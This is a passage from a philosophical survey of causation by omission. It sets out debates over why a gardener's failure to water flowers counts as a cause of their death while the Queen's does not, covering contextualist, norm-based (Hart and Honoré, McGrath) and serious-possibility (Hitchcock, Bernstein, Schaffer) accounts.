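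An egalitarian could also appeal to Alex Kaiserman's proposal that causes act collectively. If Alice and Bob hold hands around a tree, they surround it together, but neither surrounds it alone. Similarly, everybody's omissions together would have caused the flowers' death, and the Queen's omission would be only one of the causes. "The Queen's omission caused the death" would then be false, as most people think it is. But "The gardener's omission caused the death" would be false too, and most people think it is true. The proposal also does not explain why many people denied that Greta was even "one of the causes".

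Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025) make the pragmatic strategy more precise in *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*. They start from a formal theory of conversation and the idea that explanations answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different, and from these they derive subtle effects of norms on causal judgments. If the derivation succeeds, an egalitarian can account for those effects without making norms part of causation. But a theory of which explanations are useful to a listener does not by itself answer McGrath's point that people believe their denials.

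In *What Explains Causal Selection*, Woodward (2026) accepts that norms do not threaten the objectivity of causal claims in general, but rejects a single egalitarian concept of causation. He thinks people make several kinds of causal judgment, and that only some involve selection. When Suzy's rock shatters a bottle before Billy's can reach it, nobody thinks that whose rock broke it depends on how often each of them throws rocks. Experiments with simulated collisions support this. People gave the highest possible rating to the object that produced the outcome and zero to the one that arrived too late, however common each kind of event was.

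Dry leaves and lightning both contribute to a forest fire, and Woodward expects that people who select the lightning as the cause would still agree that the leaves were a cause. If the Queen's omission is like the leaves, Lewis is right that it is a cause people leave out. But Woodward also cites Cheng and Novick's 1991 finding that people do not call something a cause when it is always present, as oxygen is almost everywhere on Earth. The Queen's omission was also always present, since she had never watered these flowers. This may explain why people deny that she is a cause instead of ranking her low among the causes.

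### Whether the answer depends on who is talking

Contextualists about causation hold that a causal sentence can be true in one conversation and false in another, even if the facts it describes are the same. This view offers a reply to both of McGrath's objections. An owner who denies that the Queen caused the death would be saying and believing something true. So would a philosopher who says that the Queen did cause it, after explaining how the death depended on everyone.

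In Jonathan Schaffer's version, causation relates four things, so that one event rather than another causes one outcome rather than another. Speakers usually mention only the cause and the effect, and the conversation supplies the alternatives. Suppose 20 milligrams of a poison is enough to kill, and an assassin uses 25. In court, where the alternative is no poison, the dose caused the death. The assassin, regretting the waste, compares it with 20 milligrams and says truly that using 25 made no difference. Bebb and Beebee point out that this version can keep causation independent of our interests, since the conversation only selects which four-way relation a sentence is about. But they note that it does not separate the Queen from the gardener. The obvious alternative to not watering the flowers is watering them, and the flowers would have survived if either person had done that.

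Peter Menzies went further and argued that the same pattern of events may support a causal judgment in one context but not in another. If a conversation can rule out the Queen's visit as an alternative, the sentence that calls her a cause is false in that conversation. *Cause and Context* (Kaiserman 2016) also defends a contextualist account of causal language.

Montminy and Russo (2015), in *A Defense of Causal Invariantism*, argue that the truth of causal claims does not vary with the conversation. They complain that contextualists often change the facts of an example when they should change only the conversation. In one case, an assassin called Captain shouts "Fire!" to his assistant, and the victim hears it, ducks and survives. The shout seems not to have caused the victim's survival if a crowd was about to carry the victim out of range anyway, but it seems to have caused it if the assassins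 had plenty of time and a clear view. These are different situations, so the difference in our judgments doesn't show that the truth of a causal claim depends on the conversation.

A proper test of contextualism needs two conversations about the same situation. Bebb and Beebee discuss an example in which forest rangers investigating a fire blame the lightning, while scientists on Venus, where lightning is common and oxygen rare, blame the oxygen. An opponent of contextualism can say that both were causes and that each group mentions the one that is news to it. This is Lewis's explanation again. To refute it, a contextualist would have to show that the rangers are right to say that the oxygen was not a cause, and McGrath and Lewis disagree about exactly this kind of denial.

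Lewis's theory of 2000 also leaves some room for a speaker's point of view. He replaced simple dependence with "influence". Roughly, one event influences another if a range of "not-too-distant" changes to the first would have changed the second. In one of his examples, a fielder catches a ball that was heading for a high, thick wall with a window behind it. The catch kept the window whole only if we consider the possibility of the ball getting over or through the wall, and Lewis says that, depending on our mood, we may or may not consider it relevant. If the Queen's visit is too distant a change, his definition does not make her omission a cause. He never drew this conclusion, and he counted the absence of nerve gas as keeping us alive, although a gas attack on an ordinary room is also a remote possibility.

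Montminy and Russo hold that an event is a cause if some relevant alternative to it would have led to a significantly different outcome. Which alternatives are relevant depends partly on norms about what usually happens, how things are supposed to function and what people ought to do. These are general human standards, so they do not change with the speaker's interests. On this view, the Queen's staying away is presumably not a cause in any conversation, because no norm makes her visit a relevant alternative.

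## Making norms part of causation

Montminy and Russo use norms to decide which alternatives to an event are relevant. A better-known approach builds norms into causation by omission. Its defenders reject claim (2), that dependence is enough for causation, so they can count the gardener's omission as a cause but not the Queen's. They hold that an omission on which an outcome depends is a cause only if the missing event was, in some sense, supposed to happen. A gardener who has promised to water the flowers is supposed to water them, and the Queen is not. It is hard to say what "supposed to" means, since it has to cover missing rain as well as broken promises, and to explain how a promise could matter to what killed the flowers.

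### Normal conditions and abnormal failures

Hart and Honoré began with fires. As Summers (2018), in *Commonsense Causation in the Law*, recounts, they observed that in most cases nobody would call the oxygen in the air the cause of a fire, although there would have been no fire without it. People name a short circuit, a dropped cigarette or lightning. Hart and Honoré concluded that a cause, in the central sense of the word, interferes with the course that events would normally take. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, their theory has three steps:

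- A cause must at least be a condition that the effect needed.
- Only two kinds of needed condition can be causes: free, informed and voluntary human actions, and abnormal events. All the others are background conditions.
- If a second voluntary action or abnormal event comes between the first one and the effect, the first becomes a background condition too.

The second step rejects claim (2), because a condition can be needed and still be only background. It also allows omissions to be causes when they are abnormal failures of a normal condition. Hart and Honoré's examples include a lack of rain that ruins the corn and a failure to wrap up that leads to a cold. Someone who knows that a gardener had taken on the flowers' care will not be satisfied to hear that they died from lack of water. She will want to know why the gardener did not come. On this view, the gardener's failure to water the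 flowers is a cause of their death because regular watering by the gardener was a normal condition of their life, whereas watering by the Queen never was.

Hart and Honoré accepted that what is normal depends on the setting. Oxygen can be the cause of a fire in a laboratory that takes special precautions to exclude it. They also held that normality "is very often an artefact of human habit, custom, or convention", so on their view custom can help determine what caused something.

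Besides abnormality, Hart and Honoré have a second criterion, under which a deliberate human choice can be a cause even if it was entirely predictable. They mention deliberate omissions alongside deliberate acts. Suppose a neighbour who hates the owner notices that the gardener has not come, and leaves the flowers alone so that they will die. He has never watered them and has no duty to. He still seems to qualify as a cause under the second criterion, and so would the Queen if she had stayed away out of spite.

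Lewis could accept much of this as a description of how people pick out *the* cause from the many things an outcome depended on. The theory supports claim (4) only if it implies that background conditions are not causes at all, and observations about which condition people name do not show that.

### Duties in criminal law

Criminal courts also distinguish people like the gardener from people like the Queen. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people in the Anglo-American tradition are usually not liable for failing to prevent a harm, even if acting would have prevented it. The exceptions are people who caused the danger, people who have undertaken to help, and people with a special status, such as the victim's parents. In the English case *R v Pittwood* (1902), a railway gatekeeper named Pittwood went to lunch and left the gate open, and a train hit a hay cart and killed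 a man. Pittwood was guilty of manslaughter because his job was to keep the gate shut when trains passed. A walker who saw the open gate and left it alone would have committed no crime, although shutting it would also have saved the man.

Courts therefore have a reason to ask what an omission caused only where there was a duty to act. They then ask whether the harm would have happened if the defendant had done his duty. This practice fits three different theories equally well, although it may seem to make norms part of causation. The duty may be part of what made Pittwood's omission a cause. The walker's omission may have been a cause too, as Lewis would say, and the duty may determine only who is liable. Or neither omission may have caused anything, as Moore holds. Courts don't have to choose between these theories, because the case against the walker fails for lack of a duty before the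 question of causation arises.

Two criminal lawyers have recently disagreed about how omissions fit into causation, though neither makes duty part of causation. Stark (2025), in *Omissions, Non-Interventions and Causation*, argues that his duty to feed his cat cannot alter the physical universe, so it cannot contribute physically to the cat's malnourishment. The duty can only make it fair to hold him responsible. He raises a similar objection to Hart and Honoré's gardener example. We expect the gardener to come and remark on it when he does not, but this may show only that we hold him responsible for the dead flowers or cite him in explaining them.

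Stark nevertheless concludes that some absences must be causes, but he leaves open which ones. He accepts Schaffer's point about shootings, and he thinks a concept of causation that excluded every absence would be useless to the criminal law.

Stark criticizes Andrew Simester, who holds that there is a core of "direct" causation, a chain of physical reactions that does not depend on morality, and that omissions have a distinctive causal role outside it. Stark doubts that any part of causal responsibility is free of moral norms. Simester (2025), in *On Criminal Law's Fundamentals*, replies that Stark tends to conflate direct causation with dependence. In Simester's view, dependence does need a moral filter, but only because it "is not truly a form of causation at all". If a doctor unlawfully refuses to treat the victim of a knife attack, the stabbing is still a direct cause of the death. Simester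 grants that nobody has yet shown how direct causation can include omissions, and that until someone does, courts may do better to start from dependence.

So legal practice gives little support to the claim that norms are part of causation. Requiring a legal duty would also exclude too many causes. Flowers can die because it didn't rain, or because a neighbour who had watered them every summer out of kindness stopped, and neither case involves a breach of legal duty.

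### Three conditions that fail

McGrath looks for a broader condition. She assumes for the sake of argument that people are right to call Barry's broken promise to water Alice's plant a cause of its death, and right to deny that Carlos, the Australian stranger, caused it. She then asks what to add to dependence to get that result. She uses "would-be preventer" for an event that did not happen but would have prevented the outcome. Watering by Barry and watering by Carlos are both would-be preventers of the plant's death, so she has to say when the absence of one counts as a cause. Since preventing is itself a causal notion, she is sorting omissions into causes and non-causes, not defining causation in non-causal terms.

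She also sets aside cases in which the outcome does not depend on the omission. Suppose Bertha hates the plant and would have poured acid on it if Barry had watered it. The plant would have died anyway, but it actually died from drying up, and Barry was supposed to water it. Such cases involve preemption, which is a problem for every theory of causation.

McGrath's first proposal counts an omission as a cause if the missing event is what prevents the outcome in the closest possible world where the outcome does not happen. Unlike Lewis's rule, it compares all the worlds where the outcome does not happen, so the remoteness of the Queen's visit matters. Barry is the person who would have watered the plant if anyone had, so his omission is a cause and Carlos's is not. If Barry and Amanda both promised to water it and Barry was slightly more likely to keep his word, Amanda's omission should still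 count, so McGrath allows for several closest worlds.

The proposal fails for a deeper reason. Larry promises to water people's plants and then doesn't, because he enjoys seeing them die. He does this to Alice, and her plant dies. Her neighbour Andrew came closest to saving it. He nearly walked past her window, and if he had, he would have noticed the drooping leaves and broken in with water. In the closest world where the plant survives, Andrew saves it, so the proposal does not count Larry's omission as a cause, though it clearly seems to be one.

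The proposal also counts too many omissions as causes. Suppose Alice means to ask Andrew to water her plant while she is on holiday, but forgets, and the plant dies. Andrew is completely reliable, so in the closest world where the plant survives, she remembers to ask him and he waters it. The proposal therefore counts his not watering it as a cause, although nobody asked him to. Of the two omissions, only Alice's forgetting seems to be a cause.

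Larry ought to have watered the plant, and Andrew had no such obligation. This suggests a second proposal, that an omission is a cause if the person morally ought to have prevented the outcome. The proposal handles Larry and Andrew, but it excludes omissions that have nothing to do with morality. Kathy is late because her alarm clock did not ring, and an alarm clock has no obligations. A person's omission can also be a cause without being a moral failing. A hit man does not shoot Mr Big, who then boards his plane. His not shooting is a cause of the boarding, but nobody thinks he morally ought to have fired.

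The alarm clock and Barry may be alike in letting down a reasonable expectation. McGrath's third proposal is that an omission is a cause if it was reasonable to expect the missing event to prevent the outcome. The expectation has to be idealised, since a drought would kill plants even if there were nobody to expect rain. Larry is a problem for this proposal too. Suppose he plants a great deal of false evidence that Iris, who knows nothing about it, will water Alice's plant. It is then reasonable to expect Iris to come, so the proposal wrongly counts her not coming as a cause. If there is also plenty of evidence that Larry lies, it is not reasonable to expect him to come, so the proposal wrongly excludes his omission. McGrath attributes the failure to a difference between expectation and causation: what it is reasonable to expect depends on the evidence available at a given time, while what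 an omission caused does not.

### What is supposed to happen

Her own analysis uses a notion of the normal that is wider than morality and does not depend on evidence. In her sense, something is normal if it is supposed to happen according to some standard. People are supposed to keep promises, alarm clocks to ring at the set time, hearts to pump blood, and rain to come in April. The standards come from morality, design, biology and the regular course of nature. She compares normality with correctness, since a chess move, a quiz answer and a way of beating eggs can each be correct by its own standard.

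What is normal is what is supposed to happen, whether or not it usually does. Tadpoles are supposed to grow into frogs, although most are eaten first, and an unreliable alarm clock is still supposed to ring on time. But what usually happens can also set a standard. If Kathy always carries quarters for the payphone, it is abnormal for her to have none, even if she has only carried them by accident.

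A *normal would-be preventer* of an outcome is a missing event of a kind that, had the outcome been prevented, it would have been normal for such an event to prevent it, according to at least one standard that the actual situation sets. McGrath's analysis is then:

An omission causes an outcome if and only if both occur and the omitted event is a normal would-be preventer of either the outcome or another event that causes the outcome.

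The last clause covers chains of causes. Barry doesn't water the plant, so it dies, and a bug that feeds on it dies as a result. Barry's promise makes watering a normal way to save the plant, but not the bug. His omission still counts as a cause of the bug's death because it caused the plant's death, which caused the bug's.

By this analysis Barry's omission is a cause, since his promise sets a standard. Nothing in Carlos's situation does so, and the Queen's is the same. She has not promised to water the flowers, it is not her job, and she has never done it before. The alarm clock's silence is a cause because of what alarm clocks are for. The hit man's case presumably turns on his having been hired. Larry always lies, so by the standard of his own habits it is normal for him not to come, but one standard is enough, and his promise supplies it. With the most natural details added, the four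 proposals compare as follows:

| Omission | Do people call it a cause? | Nearest preventer | Morally ought | Reasonable to expect | Normal preventer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barry, who promised | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Carlos, or the Queen | No | No | No | No | No |
| Larry, the liar | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Andrew, whom Alice forgot to ask | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Iris, wrongly expected | No | No | No | Yes | No |
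| The alarm clock | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| The hit man | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

The analysis also handles stranger cases. Alan hikes into a forest every week to water a wild plant he likes. One dry week he forgets, and the plant dies. He owes the plant nothing, and it belongs to nobody, but his routine sets a standard, so his omission is a cause. If the Queen had watered the flowers every Tuesday for a year and then stopped, she would also be a cause of their death, which seems right.

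In *Absence and Abnormality*, Vaassen (2022) lists Judith Jarvis Thomson's 2003 paper on omissions, along with McGrath's, among the works that let norms affect which absences are causes. Thomson took omissions to be states of affairs, while McGrath leaves open what they are.

### Two kinds of revolver

Vaassen points out that several philosophers have summarised McGrath's analysis as the claim that only abnormal absences are causes. He shows that the analysis differs from this summary and argues that both are false. His counterexamples involve double prevention, in which one event brings about a second by preventing something that would have prevented the second.

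In a single-action revolver, the shooter first cocks the hammer by hand, which coils a spring and sets a catch called the sear to hold the hammer back. Pulling the trigger only moves the sear out of the way. The spring then uncoils and drives the hammer into the cartridge, and the gun fires. The gun fires because the sear no longer blocks the hammer, so the trigger works through an absence. If that absence is not a cause, there is a gap in the causal chain between pulling the trigger and the shot.

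But the absence is not abnormal. It is not unusual, because guns spend most of their time uncocked, with the sear blocking nothing. Nor is it a malfunction, because the sear is supposed to release the hammer once someone pulls the trigger. This judgment can take the trigger pull into account, since whether a device is working properly often depends on what has just happened to it. For example, a high barometer reading is correct if the air pressure is high and a fault if the needle is stuck. No moral rule or custom applies to sears. So at least one normal absence is a cause, and the claim that only abnormal absences are causes is false.

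McGrath's analysis gives the right result here because it depends on how the shot would normally have been prevented, not on whether the absence was normal. The natural answer is that the shooter would have cocked the gun and not pulled the trigger, so the sear would have held the hammer back. The sear's blocking the hammer is therefore a normal would-be preventer of the shot, and its not blocking the hammer is a cause.

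In a double-action revolver, pulling the trigger cocks the hammer and releases it in one movement, so the shooter cannot leave the gun cocked with the sear holding the hammer. The sear could prevent a shot only if the mechanism malfunctioned, so that the trigger cocked the hammer but failed to release it. The sear's blocking the hammer is therefore not a normal would-be preventer of the shot, and by McGrath's analysis its not blocking the hammer is not a cause. Yet the shot happens in the same way in both guns, with the sear out of the way and the spring driving the hammer forward.

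A defender might answer that a jammed sear is the most normal thing that could have stopped this shot. Vaassen replies that there is no reason to think a faulty sear is more normal than a faulty trigger. Even if the sear were the most reliable part of the gun and every other part failed half the time, the sear's release of the hammer would still seem to cause the shot. McGrath's clause about chains does not help either, since the sear is no more a normal preventer of the hammer's movement than it is of the shot.

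Vaassen allows that some refinement might deal with the double-action revolver, or that people might turn out not to regard the sear's absence as a cause. The second possibility would be awkward for anyone who counts absences as causes on the grounds that guns and beheadings work through them. McGrath also can't drop the requirement that a causal omission correspond to a normal preventer and treat omissions that do correspond to one as merely one kind of cause, because that requirement excludes the Queen. Without it, the analysis would still count the gardener as a cause but would leave open whether the Queen is one.

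### Which standards count

Abnormal things happen constantly, so requiring abnormality might exclude very little. McGrath can reply that the missing event must also be a normal preventer of the outcome. If the postman is ill that week, his absence is abnormal, but he would have brought letters, not water. Suppose, though, that he usually empties his water bottle over the flower bed as he passes. By McGrath's account of Kathy's quarters, even an accidental habit can set a standard, so his omission is a cause of the flowers' death along with the gardener's. That result is tolerable if he has done this every day for ten years. If he did it four times last month, it is hard to say whether his omission is a cause, and the analysis does not specify when a habit becomes a standard.

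Standards also conflict. Lobsters are supposed to be on the sea floor according to biology, but in the tank according to the practice of the shop, Frank's Fish. McGrath does not choose between such standards, because a single one is enough. Larry usually lies, but when asked his age on his birthday, he tells the truth. His answer is normal by the rules of question and answer but abnormal by his own habits, and the second standard is enough to make his not lying a cause of Harry's putting a forty-first candle on the cake.

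McGrath lets every standard in force count, so a further standard can add causes but never remove one. This avoids making causation relative to a set of norms. If it were relative, the gardener could be a cause by one set and not by another, and somebody would have to say which set applied, presumably by consulting human interests.

The same rule covers differences between societies. Suppose neighbours in one village always water each other's gardens in a drought, while in another this would be an intrusion. In both, a gardener forgets to water the flowers, the neighbour stays indoors and the flowers die. The neighbour's omission is a cause in the first village but not in the second. Each village's norms are a fact about it, like its rainfall, so a visitor from the second village should agree that the omission was a cause in the first. The rule therefore does not imply relativism about causal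 claims.

It is harder to accept that an unjust custom can determine what counts as a cause. Suppose a household expects only its daughters to carry water, and its plants die because nobody waters them. If the household's custom is the only standard, the daughters' omissions are causes and the sons' are not. McGrath could answer that morality requires the sons to help, which makes their omissions causes too. But the custom still makes the daughters' omissions causes, even if they were right to refuse. And if moral standards always count, disputes about causation become disputes about morality. On Clarke's theory, the Queen's not donating to famine relief is a cause of deaths. On McGrath's, it is a cause if the rich have a duty to donate and not otherwise.

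McGrath's account must also explain when a standard is "in force" for someone. Suppose the owner belongs to a gardening club whose members once voted that the monarch must water their flowers in any drought. By the club's rules, the Queen was supposed to come. The rule surely does not bind her, since she never joined, but McGrath needs a principle that says so. Agreement is not always required, because rules against trespass bind people who never agreed to them, although promises bind only those who make them. Her examples show that many kinds of standard can count, but not how a standard comes to apply to a particular person.

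### Whether a promise can make a causal difference

In *Causing and Nothingness*, Beebee considers a simpler norm condition, on which an absence causes an outcome if the outcome depends on it and the absence is either abnormal or breaks a moral, legal or other norm. She thinks this fairly describes ordinary judgment, but she rejects it as an account of causation because she does not think that what causes what can depend on human norms.

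McGrath's analysis has the same feature. She acknowledges that whether an omission killed a plant could depend on a promise made years ago and miles away. She suspects that people who find this absurd are thinking of actions, where a cause seems to need nothing outside the process that links it to its effect. Her reply is reasonable up to a point, since even by the plain dependence test, whether the gardener's omission mattered depends on something outside the flower bed, such as whether a neighbour was standing by with a watering can. But the neighbour's readiness affects what would have happened to the flowers without the gardener, whereas the promise affects only how likely the gardener was to come and makes no difference to the flowers once we suppose that he came.

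She answers the charge that norms would make causation subjective by separating two claims. She accepts the first, that there could be causes and effects in a world without people. Her analysis allows this, since rain could be late and plants could die even if nobody had ever had a purpose. The second claim is that causation is an entirely natural phenomenon, like gravity, and therefore not normative. She replies that natural phenomena have norms of their own. On her account, Newton found out how strongly bodies are supposed to pull on one another, and Darwin found out that a peacock's tail is supposed to attract a mate.

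This second reply is less convincing. A promise can be broken and remain binding, but if two bodies regularly failed to exert the expected force, physicists would conclude that there was no such law. "Normal" may therefore have two meanings here, and the difference between the gardener and the Queen depends on the one that applies to promises. McGrath's comparison with correctness gives her a better reply. People invented the rules of chess, but it is an objective fact that a rook may not move diagonally, whatever the players wish. It is equally objective that the gardener promised and the Queen did not. An analysis that mentions promises makes causation depend on what people have done, but not on what anyone now thinks or finds interesting. Beebee would presumably object even to that dependence.

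McGrath thinks that even if norms have no place in causation, her condition is still useful because it describes when people are willing to call an omission a cause, which philosophers like Lewis have to explain. She allows that it might seem a fine point whether the condition describes causation itself or only what people are willing to call a cause. Accepting the second reading might also seem a small concession for keeping norms out of causation. But she replies that the theories that leave norms out are far from settled. The choice matters a great deal for the puzzle, because claim (2) is false on one reading and claim (4) is false on the other.

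McGrath also expects norms to play a role elsewhere in causation, and her analysis, which covers only omissions, gives some reason to extend them to actions. When Greta enters the intersection on a green light, the collision depends equally on her driving in and on her not stopping. If dependence is enough for actions, her driving in is a cause. Her not stopping is not a cause, because no rule required her to stop, even though she did only one thing. The people Clarke and colleagues questioned rated the action and the omission about the same. To match their ratings, McGrath would have to apply the norm condition to actions as well, and then a driver who hits another car while obeying every rule would not be a cause of the crash.

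## Counting only serious possibilities

A philosopher who doubts that promises belong in causation can instead exclude the Queen by refusing to consider what would have happened if she had come. Claim (3) is still true on this proposal, but it doesn't bear on causation, because only serious possibilities do. A serious possibility is an alternative to what happened that is worth considering when we assess causes. The gardener remembering his job is a serious possibility, but the Queen visiting a stranger's flower bed is not. We must then amend claim (2) so that dependence is enough for causation only when the alternative is a serious possibility.

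### Removing the Queen from the model

Hitchcock sets three requirements for an appropriate causal model. Its equations must not imply any false counterfactuals, and it must not show one event depending on another that is not distinct from it. He calls these two requirements objective. The third, which he calls pragmatic, is that no variable should have a value that stands for a possibility we consider too remote.

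If a royal visit is too remote, W2, the variable for the Queen's watering the flowers, can only be 0, and the modeller may as well drop it. With three people, the equation becomes:

D = (1 − W1) × (1 − W3)

The death no longer depends on the Queen's omission, because W2 can take only one value. Halpern proved that whatever an outcome depends on is a cause of it, but his proof applies only to dependence within a model, so it does not make her omission a cause here.

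One of Hitchcock's own examples shows how much the list of values matters. A right-handed terrorist has to press a detonator at noon. Shortly before, a dog bites his right hand, so he presses it with his left, and the bomb explodes. If a variable for the dog has only two values, "does nothing" and "bites his hand", the bite is not a cause of the explosion, because the bomb explodes either way. If we add a third value, "mauls him so badly that he cannot press anything", the explosion depends on what the dog does, and the bite becomes a cause. Hitchcock accepts this, even though the dog, the man and the bomb are the same in both models. He thinks that someone who takes the mauling seriously might well judge that the dog's merely biting the man's hand was a cause of the explosion.

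Hitchcock notes that Lewis's theory of influence has a similar limit, since it considers only "not-too-distant" alterations of an event. An alteration is a specific event that resembles the original but may differ in detail, such as Suzy throwing her rock a moment later.

The theory fits omissions awkwardly, because watering the flowers isn't a slightly different way of not watering them. Even if we count it as an alteration, the Queen could have done anything the gardener could have. Either could have come on Monday with a full can or on Thursday with half a can, and the flowers would have thrived or merely survived. The theory can therefore exclude the Queen only by requiring that alterations be "not-too-distant".

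Woodward faced the problem in *Making Things Happen* (2003), which defines causes by what would happen under interventions. In his definition, as Marcellesi quotes it, X directly causes Y, relative to a set of variables, if some possible intervention on X would change Y while the other variables stay fixed. Woodward has to include merely possible interventions because nobody has ever intervened on many real causes. But flying the Queen to the flower bed is also a possible intervention. For omissions, he therefore considers whether the missing action was a serious possibility, which lets him count the gardener's failure as a cause but not the Queen's.

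### Omissions as nearby possibilities

In *Omissions as Possibilities* (2014), Bernstein turns the idea of remoteness into a theory of what omissions are. Her example is an airline technician who eats a snack during the half hour when he should be doing a safety check, after which the plane crashes. On her theory, his omission has three parts: an actual event (the snack), a possible event (the safety check) and a relation that makes the second a counterpart of the first. A counterpart is something in another possible world that represents how a thing in this world could have been. Just as a lump of clay could have been a statue, what the technician did in that half hour could have been a safety check.

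The possible event also has to occur in a world close to the actual one. If Barack Obama had done the safety check, the plane would not have crashed, but he would have needed to know that the check was due, know how to do it and be at the airport. Abraham Lincoln would also have needed to come back to life. The technician only had to put down his snack, so Bernstein counts only the technician's failure as an omission and calls the other two mere absences. By the same comparison, the gardener's failure is an omission and the Queen's is a mere absence.

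Closeness also works in cases that involve no promise. A London winter with frost is close to the actual winter, while one with a hungry koala in the garden is not, so the theory can give the right answers about Beebee's geranium. Bernstein's example is the headline "Earthquake; MTA Service Not Affected", about the New York transit system. The headline makes sense because an earthquake could easily have stopped the trains, but it would be absurd to add that no civil war had broken out in Manhattan.

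But Bernstein does not conclude that the technician's omission literally caused the crash, because she denies that an event in one possible world can cause anything in another. She thinks that unless causes are facts or properties, an omission can only be "causally salient", which means that the missing event would have prevented the outcome, has an actual counterpart and happens in a reasonably close world. Her theory therefore gives up claim (1) in its literal sense, as Beebee's and Dowe's do. Unlike theirs, it still distinguishes the gardener from the Queen by more than what listeners want to know.

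Salience is also vague. Suppose an aviation hobbyist is standing near the unguarded plane, knows how to do the check and has no idea that the technician will skip it. Bernstein says that the possibility of him doing the check is closer to actuality than the possibility of Obama doing it, but that her theory does not settle whether it is close enough. She considers this a good result, since people are unsure about the hobbyist too, and she prefers vagueness in salience to vagueness in causation.

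Bernstein (2015), in *Featured Philosop-her*, later used nearby worlds to broaden causation instead. She proposed a wider category, causal relevance, which covers any event that brings about the outcome in some nearby world. This includes would-be causes, such as a shot that would have killed the victim if another shot had not. The proposal offers no obvious way to exclude the Queen, because the nearby world in her case is one where she does not water the flowers and they die, as in the actual world.

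### One thing rather than another

Schaffer's contrastive theory makes the comparison explicit by giving a full causal claim the form "C rather than C* caused E rather than E*". According to Weslake, dependence makes such a claim true when C and E are distinct events that happened, C* and E* are alternatives that did not happen and were incompatible with C and E respectively, and E* would have happened if C* had.

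This resolves the case of the gardener who painted his fence. His painting the fence rather than watering the flowers caused them to die rather than live, but his painting the fence rather than taking a nap did not, since they would have died either way. It no longer matters how many other distractions he had, because the claim specifies the alternative. "Painting the fence killed the flowers" sounds odd because it does not mention watering.

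The Queen spent the week walking her dogs. Her walking them rather than watering the flowers caused the flowers to die rather than live, but her walking them rather than reading indoors did not. According to Weslake, Schaffer takes a phrase such as "the Queen's not watering the flowers" to refer to what she actually did and to set watering as the contrast. On this reading, "The Queen's not watering the flowers caused them to die" is true, and claim (4) is false. To avoid this result, a contrastive theorist has to rule out her watering the flowers as a contrast, and the form of the claim gives no reason to do so.

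Bernstein reports another contrast from Shapiro and Sober, that the gardener's failure to water the plant, rather than the Queen's, caused it to die. This matches what people want to say, but it doesn't fit Weslake's condition, which requires an alternative that didn't happen, because the Queen's failure did happen. Nor does it seem to help to imagine that the Queen failed to water the plant and the gardener watered it. The plant would then have lived, which seems to support the claim, but it would also have lived if the Queen had watered it and the gardener had not, so the same reasoning supports the reverse claim.

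Weslake rejects Schaffer's reading of omission sentences because it gives the wrong answers about the Prince of Wales and his biscuit. Weslake's own reformulated test for whether a cause is specific enough is limited to alternatives that are appropriate to treat as serious possibilities. He doesn't argue for this restriction, but notes that many philosophers think a counterfactual theory needs one.

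### Three changed cases

Suppose the Queen moves in next door to the flowers' owner. She has a key to the garden and sees the flowers wilting every day, but she has not promised to water them. The possibility that she waters them is now about as close as the possibility that the gardener does, so a rule that counts only close possibilities no longer excludes her.

Bernstein discusses almost the same case, in which a negligent neighbour promises to water a plant and does not, while a nosy neighbour with access to the plant walks past it every day without watering it. Many people hold only the negligent neighbour responsible. Beebee had objected that in such comparisons "the norms are doing the work by themselves", since nothing else makes it a closer possibility that one neighbour helps than that the other does. Bernstein replies that the two possibilities are equally close, and that the promise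 affects only who is responsible. She adds that a promise can matter less when the need is urgent. For example, she considers both surgeons responsible if a patient dies while the surgeon on call stands idle and an off-duty surgeon in the same room checks Facebook.

That reply fits a theory of responsibility better than it fits what people say about causes. Most people who read that Kate had no duty to oil the machine said that her omission did not cause the breakdown, even though she was not a remote figure like the Queen. If Kate's oiling the machine was a serious possibility, the proposal wrongly counts her omission as a cause. If it was not, only her lack of duty made it less serious, and the proposal becomes a version of McGrath's.

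Suppose a car hits the gardener on Monday and he spends the week in a coma. Bernstein compares two bystanders who know how to save a choking man, one of whom is physically incapacitated. She holds that the incapacitated bystander saving him is a more remote possibility, and by the same reasoning the gardener watering the flowers is now remote too. But the accident seems to have caused the flowers' death, and only by keeping the gardener away. If his absence was not a cause, the accident worked through a link that was not itself a cause.

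Hitchcock's treatment of another example shows how this can happen. A boulder falls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The fall doesn't seem to have saved his life, since it endangered him. But if we add a variable for whether a boulder is one metre from his head, the fall counts as a cause of his survival. We hold fixed that the boulder is there and suppose that it never fell. The hiker would not have seen it coming, so it would have hit him. Hitchcock rejects this model because he finds it too far-fetched that a boulder would be there without having fallen. If a hidden machine launched a second boulder whenever the first one fell, he would take the possibility seriously and agree that the fall saved the hiker.

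Two values may each be a serious possibility while their combination is not. It is a serious possibility that the gardener waters the flowers if the car misses him, but not if it hits him. To test whether his omission is a cause, we suppose that he watered them even though the accident still happened, which is far-fetched. A defender could let the imagined week differ from the actual one from before the accident, so that his watering the flowers is a serious possibility again. But the defender would then have to say how far back the difference may begin. If it may begin years earlier, the Queen could have taken up gardening and bought the house next door, and her watering the flowers would be a serious possibility too.

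Finally, suppose someone promises to water the flowers but is certain not to, like McGrath's liar Larry. If seriousness requires some real chance, his watering them is not a serious possibility, yet his omission seems clearly to be a cause. Bernstein considers a racist bystander who could save a choking man but would never save someone of the man's race. She holds that in an emergency only the bystander's abilities at that moment matter, so his character does not excuse him. But watering flowers is less urgent, since it can wait for days. In a less urgent case, that of a drug company that habitually skips its trials, she says the company is responsible because it earlier failed to correct the habit. The same problem arises for that earlier failure, because a contented liar may have been just as certain never to reform.

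The cases separate three things that "serious possibility" might mean:

| Watering by | Likely? | Close, given the person's access and knowledge? | Supposed to happen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gardener, who forgot | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The Queen, at Balmoral | No | No | No |
| The Queen, next door with a key | Perhaps | Yes | No |
| The gardener, in a coma | No | No | Yes |
| The certain promise-breaker | No | Yes | Yes |

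### Probability, nearness and norms

Hitchcock does not rely on probability, though it seems the simplest of the three. He specifies that the hiker is determined to duck, yet still takes seriously the possibility that the hiker does not, because he might have been looking the wrong way or had tired muscles. A probability threshold also gives strange results for groups. Suppose a thousand people walk past the flowers, and each has an independent one in a thousand chance of stopping to water them. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. It is then a serious possibility that somebody waters the flowers, but not that any particular passer-by does, so the passers-by together would be a cause of the flowers' death although none of them would be individually.

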